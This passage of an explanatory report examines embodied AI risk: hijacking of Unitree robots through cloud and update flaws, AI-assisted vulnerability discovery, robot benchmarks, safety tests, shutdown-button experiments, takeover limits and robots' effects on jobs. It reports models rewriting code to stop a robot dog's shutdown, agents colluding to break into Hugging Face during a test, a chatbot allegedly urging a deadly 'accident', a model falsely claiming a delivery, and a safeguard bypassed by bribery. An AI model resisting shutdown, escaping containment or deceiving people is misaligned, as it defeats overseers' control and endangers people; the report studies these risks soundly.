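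An infection that spreads by Bluetooth can only reach nearby robots, so it could run through a laboratory or a warehouse but would not reach a robot alone in a flat unless another one came near. A flaw in a cloud service can expose robots at any distance. In the conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao say they used such a flaw to take over any G1 connected to the internet. If they are right, the main condition for capturing a large fleet of humanoids has already existed at least once.

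Researchers also found that the G1 sent data to its maker without telling the owner. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) recorded ten minutes of the robot's traffic and found that it sent a report to outside servers every five minutes. Each report contained the battery's state, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of every joint, and a list of running software services. The robot's microphones and cameras were also feeding data to its internal software, but the researchers could not confirm that any sound or pictures left the robot. Some later accounts omit this distinction, including a caption in *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by the security company Recorded Future, which describes the G1 as "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data".

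Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, which averages out at roughly 0.1 kilobits a second, but the researchers also give a rate of about 1,000 kilobits a second for the connection to the same server. The higher figure may reflect short bursts or other traffic that they didn't decode. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it isn't safe to conclude either that the robot only reports its battery level or that it streams video abroad. Findings like these have since become part of the American case for an import ban.

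Unitree may be no more careless than other makers. Researchers buy its robots because they are cheap and easy to get, so they find more flaws in them. The researchers who criticised the G1's data reports also called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so other commercial robots may be less secure. Still, makers differ. According to the survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), specialists widely treat Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot as a benchmark for security, while Unitree's robots have repeatedly had flaws that affected the entire fleet. Expensive robots for professional users can be insecure too. Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, and knew of no fix for them.

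In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, published an analysis of 255 known robot flaws from a public database. An attacker could exploit 65.5% of them over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 49.8%, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. It judged that about a third could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this is its own assessment and that nobody has demonstrated such attacks.

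### Is it really one software update?

Taken literally, RAND's phrase describes an attacker who sends a malicious update that the robots accept as genuine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) gives this some support. It lists a weakness in how Unitree protects its update files, which appeared to affect every product the company sold in February 2026. An attacker could alter an update file and the robot would still accept it. But at that time there was no publicly documented way to get an altered file into the update process, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw.

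A manufacturer could take control of its robots without exploiting a flaw, because they are designed to accept its updates. A government that could compel the manufacturer to act, or a criminal who broke into its systems, would have the same access. This is one reason Vermeer and colleagues think that dependence on Chinese robots would add to the danger for the United States. The flaws in Unitree's robots don't show whether any government would use this access.

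Central control also helps defenders. SharkNinja and Unitree could both fix flaws on their own servers, for every owner at once. The danger is greatest when an attacker finds a flaw before the maker does, or when owners have to update the flawed software on their robots themselves.

An update can't give a robot new hardware, either, such as another hand, a bigger battery or a faster processor. A hijacked humanoid of 2026 could not run anything like the largest AI models on board. An attacker could instead run the AI on a remote server and send instructions over the network, but then the owner or the network operator could stop the robot by cutting its connection. That would not work if the AI were on board.

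### AI has made flaws cheaper to find

In RAND's scenario, an AGI does the hacking, but present AI already does some of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that AI results on the institute's cyber tasks had moved ahead of the earlier trend. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

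Those agents attacked computers, but AI tools have also helped find flaws in robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used one on the Hookii lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. They gave it only the name of each product. With people guiding it and stepping in for safety, the tool helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed about 33 hours.

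This evidence is useful, but it doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that AI has "fundamentally disrupted" robot security. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the tool and sells security for robots. The times are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, far less than the "months" of specialist work mentioned in the paper's summary. Two of the 38 flaws came from reading the code, without a working demonstration. A more cautious reading is that AI helps competent attackers work faster and lets less expert ones attempt more. The study didn't test how far a complete beginner would get.

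Defenders can use the same tools. In December 2026 Anthropic showed that its Claude models, without hints, could find 11 of 21 known bugs in existing software, as well as new ones that developers then began to patch. For robots, however, persuading someone to fix flaws seems to be a bigger bottleneck than finding them. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report their findings, the exoskeleton's maker replied that it wasn't accepting security reports. If AI finds flaws faster but makers don't fix them any faster, the number of known, unfixed flaws will grow.

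### How many robots could one flaw capture?

Nobody has measured this for humanoids, but a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose 100,000 humanoids are in use, roughly China's expected output for 2026. Suppose 25% come from one maker, which is close to the recent market shares of Agibot and Unitree. Suppose also that an attacker can reach 40% of that maker's robots through a shared flaw, and that half of those are switched on. The last two figures are only assumptions. The attacker would then control

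100,000 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5,000 robots

Doubling any one of the four numbers doubles the answer, so the formula alone doesn't make one factor more important than another. The factors do differ in how much they could plausibly change. The next table changes one factor at a time, over ranges that are again only illustrative.

| Factor | Low value | Robots captured | High value | Robots captured |
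|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 50,000 | 2,500 | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| Share from one maker | 10% | 2,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Share the attacker can reach | 1% | 125 | 100% | 12,500 |
| Share switched on | 25% | 2,500 | 90% | 9,000 |

The share of robots that an attacker can reach matters most, because its low and high values give results that differ a hundredfold. The low value represents a flaw that works only over Bluetooth, against owners who mostly keep their robots apart. The high value represents a flaw in the cloud service, like the one Qu and colleagues describe, if every robot is online. This share is also the factor people can change fastest. A maker can repair its servers in days, and owners can put their robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, as Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree's customers to do in 2025. The number of robots in use matters more over several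 years, since it could keep growing long after 2026.

Shared flaws can make the worst case much larger than the average of 5,000 robots. In this example, 12,500 of the maker's robots are switched on. If each had an independent 40% chance of being open to attack, the number vulnerable would almost always fall between about 4,890 and 5,110. But robots with the same software tend to be vulnerable together. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting all 12,500, two and a half times the average, and otherwise gets none. Owners would also get little warning, since a fleet like this can look safe until someone finds the flaw.

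### What could 5,000 hijacked robots do?

An attacker who took control of 5,000 of the robots of 2026 could do much less with them than RAND's table suggests. If their uses matched Counterpoint's figures for humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, more than 3,000 would be in entertainment, research, education or data collection, and only about 900 in factories and warehouses. They would be scattered across many cities, and their batteries would soon run down. The RoboColosseum results suggest that present AI could do little with them on unfamiliar tasks. An attacker could have people steer the robots by remote control, but would then need roughly one operator for each robot. A skilled and general AI would remove that limit, which is why RAND's argument depends so heavily on AGI.

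Some kinds of harm, though, require very little skill from the robot. Laflamme warns that an attacker could switch off collision detection on a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to injure a child it walked into. Stopping every robot in a warehouse requires no dexterity, and neither does spying. Many humanoids are in laboratories, which may contain what a spy wants to see. On present evidence, espionage and disruption are more realistic uses of a captured fleet than organised violence.

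Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practice, properly applied, could deal with those risks. They reserve their strongest proposals, including some bans, for the most capable machines. The flaws found so far partly support their confidence in existing practice, since many were basic failures, such as shared credentials or commands that needed no password, which engineers have known for decades how to avoid. But only about half of the robot flaws in the public database have a confirmed fix, so many makers are evidently not applying that practice properly, and Recorded Future expects price competition to make security even less of a priority for them.

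RAND gives no probability for the catastrophe it describes or for any of the steps that lead to it, which makes its argument hard to weigh against other dangers. Multiplying separate guesses for its four premises would not give a sound estimate, because the premises depend on one another. A capable AI would be better both at finding flaws and at using robot bodies. Recorded Future calls a major incident involving a robot's software and its physical actions "almost certain" within ten years. Its examples are a long factory shutdown, an injury caused by a hijacked robot, and a robot used to map a secret site. None of these would require AGI or thousands of robots.

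## What does a body add to the danger of a misused or misaligned AI?

Even if nobody hijacks a robot, its owner may misuse it, or the AI that runs it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Chatbots already pose both risks. The Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit that launched in 2026 to build up research on the safety of robot models, argues that a body makes these risks worse, largely because an AI with a body doesn't need a person to act for it.

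Software can send an email or delete a file on its own, but to get a box carried across town it has to persuade a person, who may refuse or call the police. The institute calls this the human bottleneck. Its example is a lawsuit alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini gave a user the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck, its digital records and the witnesses. The user waited for the truck, gave up and went home. The institute says the human bottleneck would not have prevented the harm if Gemini had controlled a robot.

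The example doesn't fit the argument very well. If the allegations are true, the man had already gone along with the plan, which failed because no truck came, and a robot would have found no truck either. The institute also concedes that this behaviour arose in a long conversation and that it knows of no evidence that current models pursue such goals unprompted, though it expects home robots to have long conversations with their owners too. The general argument is sounder, because most people would refuse to help with a killing and some would report the request, whereas a robot would refuse only if its developers had managed to make it refuse.

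### What a robot has that a chatbot lacks

Most obviously, a body adds physical force. The institute worries mainly about robots that do well in tests and then cause harm in situations the tests didn't cover. Onboard computing makes such robots harder to supervise. The institute is less worried about robots that often drop plates or bump into people, because customers won't accept them.

A body may also make an AI more persuasive. The institute suggests that people will trust expressive, human-like machines more than a chat window and depend on them more, so a misaligned AI that still needed human help could get it more easily. This is plausible, but if the Gemini case happened as alleged, a chatbot can be persuasive enough without a body.

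A robot's sensors make it useful to a spy even if it is clumsy. A home robot, for example, has to keep its cameras on to do its job, and over time it learns the floor plan and the family's schedule.

The institute also suggests, more speculatively, that having a body may itself be a route to general intelligence. Robots have little training data and their mistakes can have serious consequences, which may push developers towards AI that learns efficiently from experience. If so, the first AGI might have a body from the start.

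### Can general models steer a body?

The human bottleneck disappears only if the AI can use the robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings, tested this with five general models and one that Google had trained specially for robots. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. The robot's own software did the mapping and avoided obstacles, so the test measured judgement rather than dexterity. At each step the model chose one action, such as driving forward, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model tried six tasks, five times each. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the building.

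| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in several short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 27% | 100% |

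The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of attempts, against 95% for people. The models did worst on the social tasks. Grok 4, for example, announced that it had delivered the butter and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed taking it. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute that score to luck, because after repeated failures the robot had drifted round a corner and ended up close to its target.

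The version of Gemini trained for robots scored only 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't improve this kind of practical judgement, but the gap between it and the other version of Gemini was four attempts out of 30, which could easily be chance.

The robot also had accidents. One model steered it down some stairs, and the models avoided stairs only after the researchers told them the robot had wheels. Another time, a model that was trying to warn people about a staircase moved closer to photograph it and drove off the edge. An AI with good intentions can still hurt somebody if it controls its body poorly.

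Andon Labs doesn't seem to have rerun Butter-Bench publicly with 2026 models, but other experiments have tested newer models. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that this team completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. Claude Opus 4.1, the model used in the experiment, could not do the tasks alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot.

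Less than a year later, a newer model did most of this without the staff. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in three trials. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the team that hadn't.

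Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball but couldn't nudge the ball back, which requires quick corrections after each touch. The large gains were in connecting to the robot and writing its software, and they were measured against two teams of beginners, who are easy to outperform at this work. These gains still matter for misuse, because the difficulty of getting unfamiliar hardware to work used to stop many people from trying. Ilie and colleagues also say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics. If that is right, a developer could release a model that is much better at using robots without intending to.

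Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested a more worrying task. An AI agent had to program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split this into five subtasks, simulated them, and tested 15 models against a standard set by its staff with the help of coding agents. Over ten simulations, the best model, Claude Fable 5, reached the standard at least once on four subtasks, but its average did so on only three. It fell well short on building a three-dimensional map from video. With a real drone, Fable 5 tracked a person more closely than the staff's program did, but it couldn't get from room to room, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

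The drone result suggests that AI will be capable of surveillance well before skilled handwork, since tracking was among the models' best subtasks and doesn't require fingers. It doesn't show that an AI could follow somebody through a city, because the drone flew slowly in one office with few people about. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect that once models reliably match such a standard, there will be pressure to treat human oversight as a cost.

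### Do a chatbot's safeguards still work in a robot?

The Physical AI Safety Institute doubts that a chatbot's safeguards will work as well in a robot. Its evidence comes from another part of Butter-Bench, in which Sharrock and colleagues let the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and asked for improper favours in return for fixing it. In one case they asked for a picture of an open laptop at an empty desk. The screen showed a document, clearly marked confidential, about staff who were losing their jobs.

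Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen, but it told the user where the laptop was after he offered to come and close it. The institute concludes that Claude's safeguard against revealing secrets is shallow, because it works in text but fails with a camera. Sharrock and colleagues more cautiously suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential. Claude's reply supports this explanation, since it described the screen as showing what looked like an email inbox. The paper describes individual exchanges and gives no failure rate. The test is therefore weak evidence about Claude's willingness to leak secrets, though a robot still can't protect a confidential document if it doesn't recognise it as one.

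Barez and his colleagues have induced robots controlled by language models to accept harmful instructions, which is further evidence that robots' safeguards can fail.

Robots also need a different sort of safeguard. Barez points out that a chatbot shouldn't give anyone a bomb recipe, whereas the safety of a robot's action depends on the situation, as with his kettle of boiling water. Examples of such situations are expensive to collect because somebody has to stage each one with a real robot or build it in a simulator, and in that time a chatbot developer can write thousands of test questions.

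Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests for this kind of judgement, called ASIMOV after the science-fiction writer. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, by Sermanet and colleagues (2025), introduced the first. It also tested models given a "constitution", a set of written rules about safe behaviour, and found that amending the rules automatically could bring the models' answers closer to the desired ones.

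The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, draws partly on records of real injuries, because a programmer wouldn't think of many of the dangerous cases. The source of these records adds about 500,000 injury reports a year, with descriptions of what happened, according to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025). One part of the test covers whether models know, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't be given hot coffee. Another part gives the model a limit, such as a ban on lifting more than 20 kilograms, and checks whether the model obeys it.

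In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, a test for models that supervise a robot's work while a separate VLA produces the movements. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it checks whether the supervising model refuses unsafe commands, flags impossible tasks and asks a person for help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's latest supervising model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and restarted it only when the area was clear.

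That is encouraging, although Google ran the test on its own model. The ASIMOV tests mainly measure whether a model recognises danger and makes the right decision about it. A robot could pass and still spill the coffee on the child, because a correct decision doesn't guarantee an accurate movement. A robot that moves accurately may also not know that coffee burns.

Google DeepMind evidently doesn't assume that good behaviour in text is enough. The model card for the supervising model, which summarises its tests and risks, covers harmful content and physical safety separately (Google DeepMind, 2026). The model does about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, on harmful content, and its significant gains are in physical safety.

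Some tools for studying chatbots may still be useful. The institute's researchers looked inside VLAs and found that concepts learned from text and images had survived the robot training and were associated with how the model reasoned about behaviour. If that holds more widely, researchers might be able to detect a dangerous plan before the robot moves. But the institute warns that many of these tools may not work on an action expert like the one in π0.5.

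### A robot dog with a shutdown button

A safeguard's failure matters less if someone can turn the robot off. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested whether a shutdown button works when the AI can alter the robot's software. Palisade gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by changing the relevant code.

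Ten trials are too few to establish a rate, since three out of ten is consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence. The trials do show that the behaviour can occur with a real robot. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

Some evidence suggests that this resistance comes from confusion about instructions rather than an instinct for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier, software-only version of Palisade's test. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its task and had misjudged which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing shutdown mattered more than the task, the model no longer resisted.

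However, clear instructions may not be enough for every model. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), another study of software agents, found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Results varied widely with the model and the wording. Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between telling a model to allow shutdown and telling it that shutdown outranks its task.

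A robot that disables its off switch to finish a patrol is as hard to stop as one that does so to survive. Engineers can largely avoid this problem by wiring the switch to cut the power directly, without going through any software that the model can edit. Palisade's test shows why they should do this, but it doesn't show that a model could defeat such a switch.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

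Developers can limit the damage a software agent does in several ways. They can test it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, before connecting it to the real one. If the agent deletes the wrong files, they can restore a backup. They can also test a new version offline by giving it recorded requests and comparing its answers with the old version's. These methods work well because a computer system consists of data, which can be copied exactly.

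Nobody can copy a kitchen like that, because a simulator contains only the objects and physics that somebody put into it. During the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The command was valid, so a simulated warehouse would have caught the mistake only if someone had included the table.

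Project Pilot compares simulation with the real world more directly. In simulation, where Andon Labs scored each subtask separately, Fable 5 could reach the standard for navigation. On the real drone, errors in its map of the office carried over into everything that used the map, and the drone hit the wall. Simulation was still useful for the task of following a person. Fable 5 built its own rough simulation, which exposed some easy bugs even though it didn't match the real test environment.

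Recordings are limited in a different way, because they show only the results of the old model's movements. If a new model reaches for a cup from the other side, the recordings can't show whether the cup would have fallen. A developer has to test the movement to find out, which would be irresponsible if the cup held boiling water and a child were standing underneath.

It is also harder for a person to approve a robot's actions in advance. A person can read an email before an agent sends it, but nobody can check each movement of a robot that takes fifty commands a second. Instead, a person has to approve the whole task and step in if something goes wrong, as the event's organiser did by grabbing the runaway robot dog and turning it off before it hit anything. Stopping a robot isn't always safe, though. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on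 somebody.

Software can also do serious harm without a body. Nobody can retrieve a secret once an agent has published it, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test. The difference between software and robots is one of degree, but it is large where people can get hurt, because an injured hand can't be restored from a backup. This strengthens the case for slow, light robots, and for speed and force limits that don't depend on the model's judgement.

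### Hired hands, off switches and factories

An AI doesn't need a robot to act in the physical world if it can pay somebody. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, the founders of Andon Labs described AI agents that hire people and run physical shops. A hired worker may not know what a job is for, so the AI may not have to persuade anyone to do something they recognise as wrong. The Physical AI Safety Institute accepts that it would "certainly" be easier today for AI systems to get people to act than to control a robot.

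Numbers also help the AI. Suppose that one person in 100 would agree to a plainly harmful request. An AI that asked 300 people would then find at least one helper with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. But if only 5% of those who refused told the authorities, there would also be about 15 reports. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the human bottleneck protects society less through refusal than through witnesses. A capable robot would remove those witnesses. It might create other evidence, since it records video as it works, provided that nobody has erased the recordings.

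Robots are easier to find and switch off than software, which can run on a rented server anywhere and copy itself to another. A robot is in one place, and a mobile robot's battery soon runs down. This gives defenders an advantage, but it has limits. The model may be running elsewhere, so it could still control another robot after the first is seized. A person can restrain a robot dog but not a wheel loader. A robot's purpose is also much harder to see than its body, since a kitchen robot holding a knife looks the same whatever it is about to do.

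Robots' clumsiness is the best protection at present. They still fail at most unfamiliar tasks, and The Next Web describes them as far from ready for the home. A plan that needed a robot to gather parts, assemble them and carry them somewhere would almost certainly fail today. Clumsiness does much less to prevent spying or accidents like the one on the stairs, and it may not last. The institute expects the obstacles to be overcome within years rather than decades. Project Fetch partly supports this, since models got much better at programming the robot dog in under a year but still couldn't control the ball.

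An AI would need far more than robot bodies to hold power for long against human resistance. Robots need electricity, spare parts and eventually replacements, and people run most of the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. Anthropic makes a related distinction between controlling existing hardware and designing, building and improving new hardware. If half of the working robots broke down each year and nobody repaired them, a fleet of 100,000 would shrink to 12,500 in three years, and it would stop much sooner if people cut off the electricity. This dependence on people seems a strong reason to doubt that robots like today's could support a lasting takeover. That reason would weaken if robots took over making and repairing robots and running power stations, but few humanoids do factory work of any kind yet.

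## How could widespread robots change work, private life and the balance of power?

Robots could disrupt society even if they do exactly what their owners want. An employer might use them to replace staff, and a government might use them to replace police officers. Makers still ship only tens of thousands of humanoids a year, too few to measure such effects. The best evidence on jobs comes from older industrial robots that repeat a fixed task, such as the welding arms in car factories. Claims about economic growth and political power rest mainly on arguments and calculations about machines that don't exist yet.

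### What industrial robots did to jobs in the United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied the United States between 1990 and 2007, when industry added about one robot for every thousand workers. They compared commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from its industries. In outline, the calculation is

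exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per worker in that industry)

A town full of car workers counts as highly exposed because the car industry bought more robots than any other. But a struggling industry might buy robots while cutting jobs for other reasons, and those job losses would then be wrongly attributed to the robots. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo used how fast the same industries had adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in using them. They also checked that the exposed areas had not already followed different trends from other areas between 1970 and 1990.

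They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and on building sites, which lost business when factory workers lost their pay. The national effect was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot and 0.42% of wages, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they also depend on a model of trade between areas.

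Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied a similar method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found a different result. Each robot was associated with a loss of 1.7 manufacturing jobs and a gain of about 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly in firms that sell services such as computing, cleaning or security to other businesses. The effect on total employment was close to zero. Neither the manufacturing loss nor the gain elsewhere is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level when measured in jobs, although the percentage change in manufacturing employment gives somewhat stronger evidence of a loss. The study is therefore better evidence against a large overall loss than for the exact size of the gain in services.

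The German total also doesn't show how the effects differed between workers. Workers already in the factories mostly kept their jobs, and many moved to new and better-paid tasks in the same plant. Young people lost the chance to start in a factory and began in services instead, though more of them also went to university. Workers who had to leave their plant lost significant earnings. A count of jobs misses some of this, because part of a first job's value is the later jobs it leads to. Brookings describes a measure called "career value", which uses a worker's current occupation and local labour market to estimate their expected lifetime earnings.

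Institutions and trade probably explain part of the difference between the countries. In Germany, the loss of factory jobs was concentrated in regions with weaker unions, and the new service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito found that cheaper robots increased employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries produced more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which reviews this work, cautions against applying the American estimates mechanically to other countries or to humanoids. That seems right, because the same machines reduced employment in one rich country and increased it in another. Multiplying 3.3 jobs by a forecast of humanoid sales would therefore not give a sensible estimate of job losses.

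### When a robot creates jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model helps to explain both results. It treats production as a set of tasks, some of which robots can do. When robots take over a task, they replace the people who did it (the displacement effect). But they also make production cheaper, so customers buy more or have more to spend on other things, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect).

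A simplified version shows how the two compete. Let θ be the share of tasks that robots do, Y the output, and k the number of workers per unit of output if people did everything. Employment is then

L = k × (1 − θ) × Y

If robots take over half of the tasks in a factory that used none before, output has to double to keep the same number of people in work. If they take over 90%, output has to grow tenfold, and at 99%, a hundredfold. Robots can raise employment in an industry when they do a small part of the work and demand grows strongly as the product's price falls. They are much less likely to do so when they do nearly all of the work, because few products sell a hundred times as much when they become cheaper.

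The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the robot saves. In the model, the saving is

π = 1 − (cost of the task with a robot ÷ cost of the task with a worker)

If a robot can do a $20 task for $19, a firm that uses it saves only 5%. The firm may still replace the worker, but prices hardly fall, so little new demand appears anywhere. If the robot can do the task for $4, the firm saves 80% and demand grows much more. A mediocre robot can therefore be worse for workers as a group than an excellent one, provided that plenty of tasks remain for people.

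This saving also changes when wages change. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compared similar manufacturers on either side of state borders and found that a 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average. This is evidence that employers respond to relative costs as the model assumes. Workers may therefore have less room to bargain for higher pay once a usable robot is on sale, even before their employer has bought one.

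Technology can also create new tasks, which the formula doesn't include. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgement and help them learn skills faster, but that developers and employers have reasons to invest too little in such AI. Their proposals include tax changes and investment in health care and education. Robotics companies face the same choice when they decide whether to build a machine that helps a nurse lift a patient or one that replaces the nurse.

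### Which workers have most at stake?

General-purpose robots would threaten different workers than chatbots do, because a capable robot could do physical work. Fortune (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 30% of workers, including cooks, mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, had no exposure to AI because language models can't do physical work.

In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) ranked 774 American occupations by how closely they match what developers want physical AI to do. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping, moving over rough ground and reasoning about tasks. They then had a language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities, from finger dexterity to oral expression. An occupation scores highly if it depends on the abilities most closely related to the robot capabilities.

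Pile-driver operators were the most exposed, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. University teachers of foreign languages were the least exposed. Exposure was higher in jobs with lower wages and lower educational requirements, though airline pilots ranked fourteenth. Exposure to language models, by contrast, is often highest in well-paid office work.

The ranking only compares occupations with one another, so it can't be used to estimate how many jobs are at risk. Sartor and colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. They deliberately leave out whether a robot can do the work today, what it would cost and whether regulators would allow it. Sewing by hand, for example, scores highly because it depends on dexterity, which present robots lack. The researchers' comparison with software suggests caution about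 how quickly automation could spread. They cite one study in which language models could complete about half of the text-based tasks within their reach at average human quality or better, and another in which only 11% of large American companies had integrated AI deeply.

The early effects on work may be hard to see. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while people continue to pick, pack and deal with problems. The job title stays the same and nobody is dismissed, but the company may offer fewer hours or raise pay more slowly. Ordinary employment statistics record whether a person has a job but usually don't capture changes in the work itself, so they could show very little for some time after robots have begun to affect wages.

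### What if robots could do every task?

In the past, people who lost work to a machine could move to tasks that no machine could do. Embodied AGI might remove that option, because it could do the new tasks too. In the formula, θ would then reach 1, and no increase in output would bring the jobs back.

Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how cheap robot labour might be if AI could already do all human cognitive work. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

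That leaves out a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of industrial robots goes to the specialists who install, program and maintain them. If the same share applied here, the robot would cost $90,000 in all and take about 18 weeks to pay for itself. If it also worked at a quarter of a person's speed, it would take nearly a year and a half. But a general robot might need much less programming, and even the longer payback time would tempt many employers.

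The robot's cost would also limit wages. Suppose the $90,000 robot lasts five years, works 5,000 hours a year and is as fast as a person. It would then cost $3.60 an hour, plus electricity and the cost of running the AI. An employer would have no reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. People could still find jobs, but perhaps not at a wage they could live on.

Some work would survive because customers want a person to do it. Binder mentions babysitting and singing. The amount of employment this would support depends on customers' tastes and on how much they can pay, and those who have lost their own wages could afford less. People could also live on something other than wages, such as shares in the companies that own the robots or payments from the state, but they would then depend on whoever controlled those payments.

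### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work in a factory, they could also build more robots and more factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, call the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". A country that doubled its factories today would not have enough people to staff them, but if it could also manufacture the workers, each round of production could make the next one larger.

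In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this transformation into three phases. First, AI tells human workers what to do and how. Then machines build more machines without human help. In the last phase, factories assemble products atom by atom. They discuss a case for an economy that doubles every week, but nobody has an atom-by-atom factory, so a forecast based on one is much more speculative than a forecast based on robots.

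Binder's estimate doesn't depend on any inventions beyond AGI and the robots it controls. He starts from the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

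An automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. An automated economy could put far more into growth. Binder calculates that it would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output.

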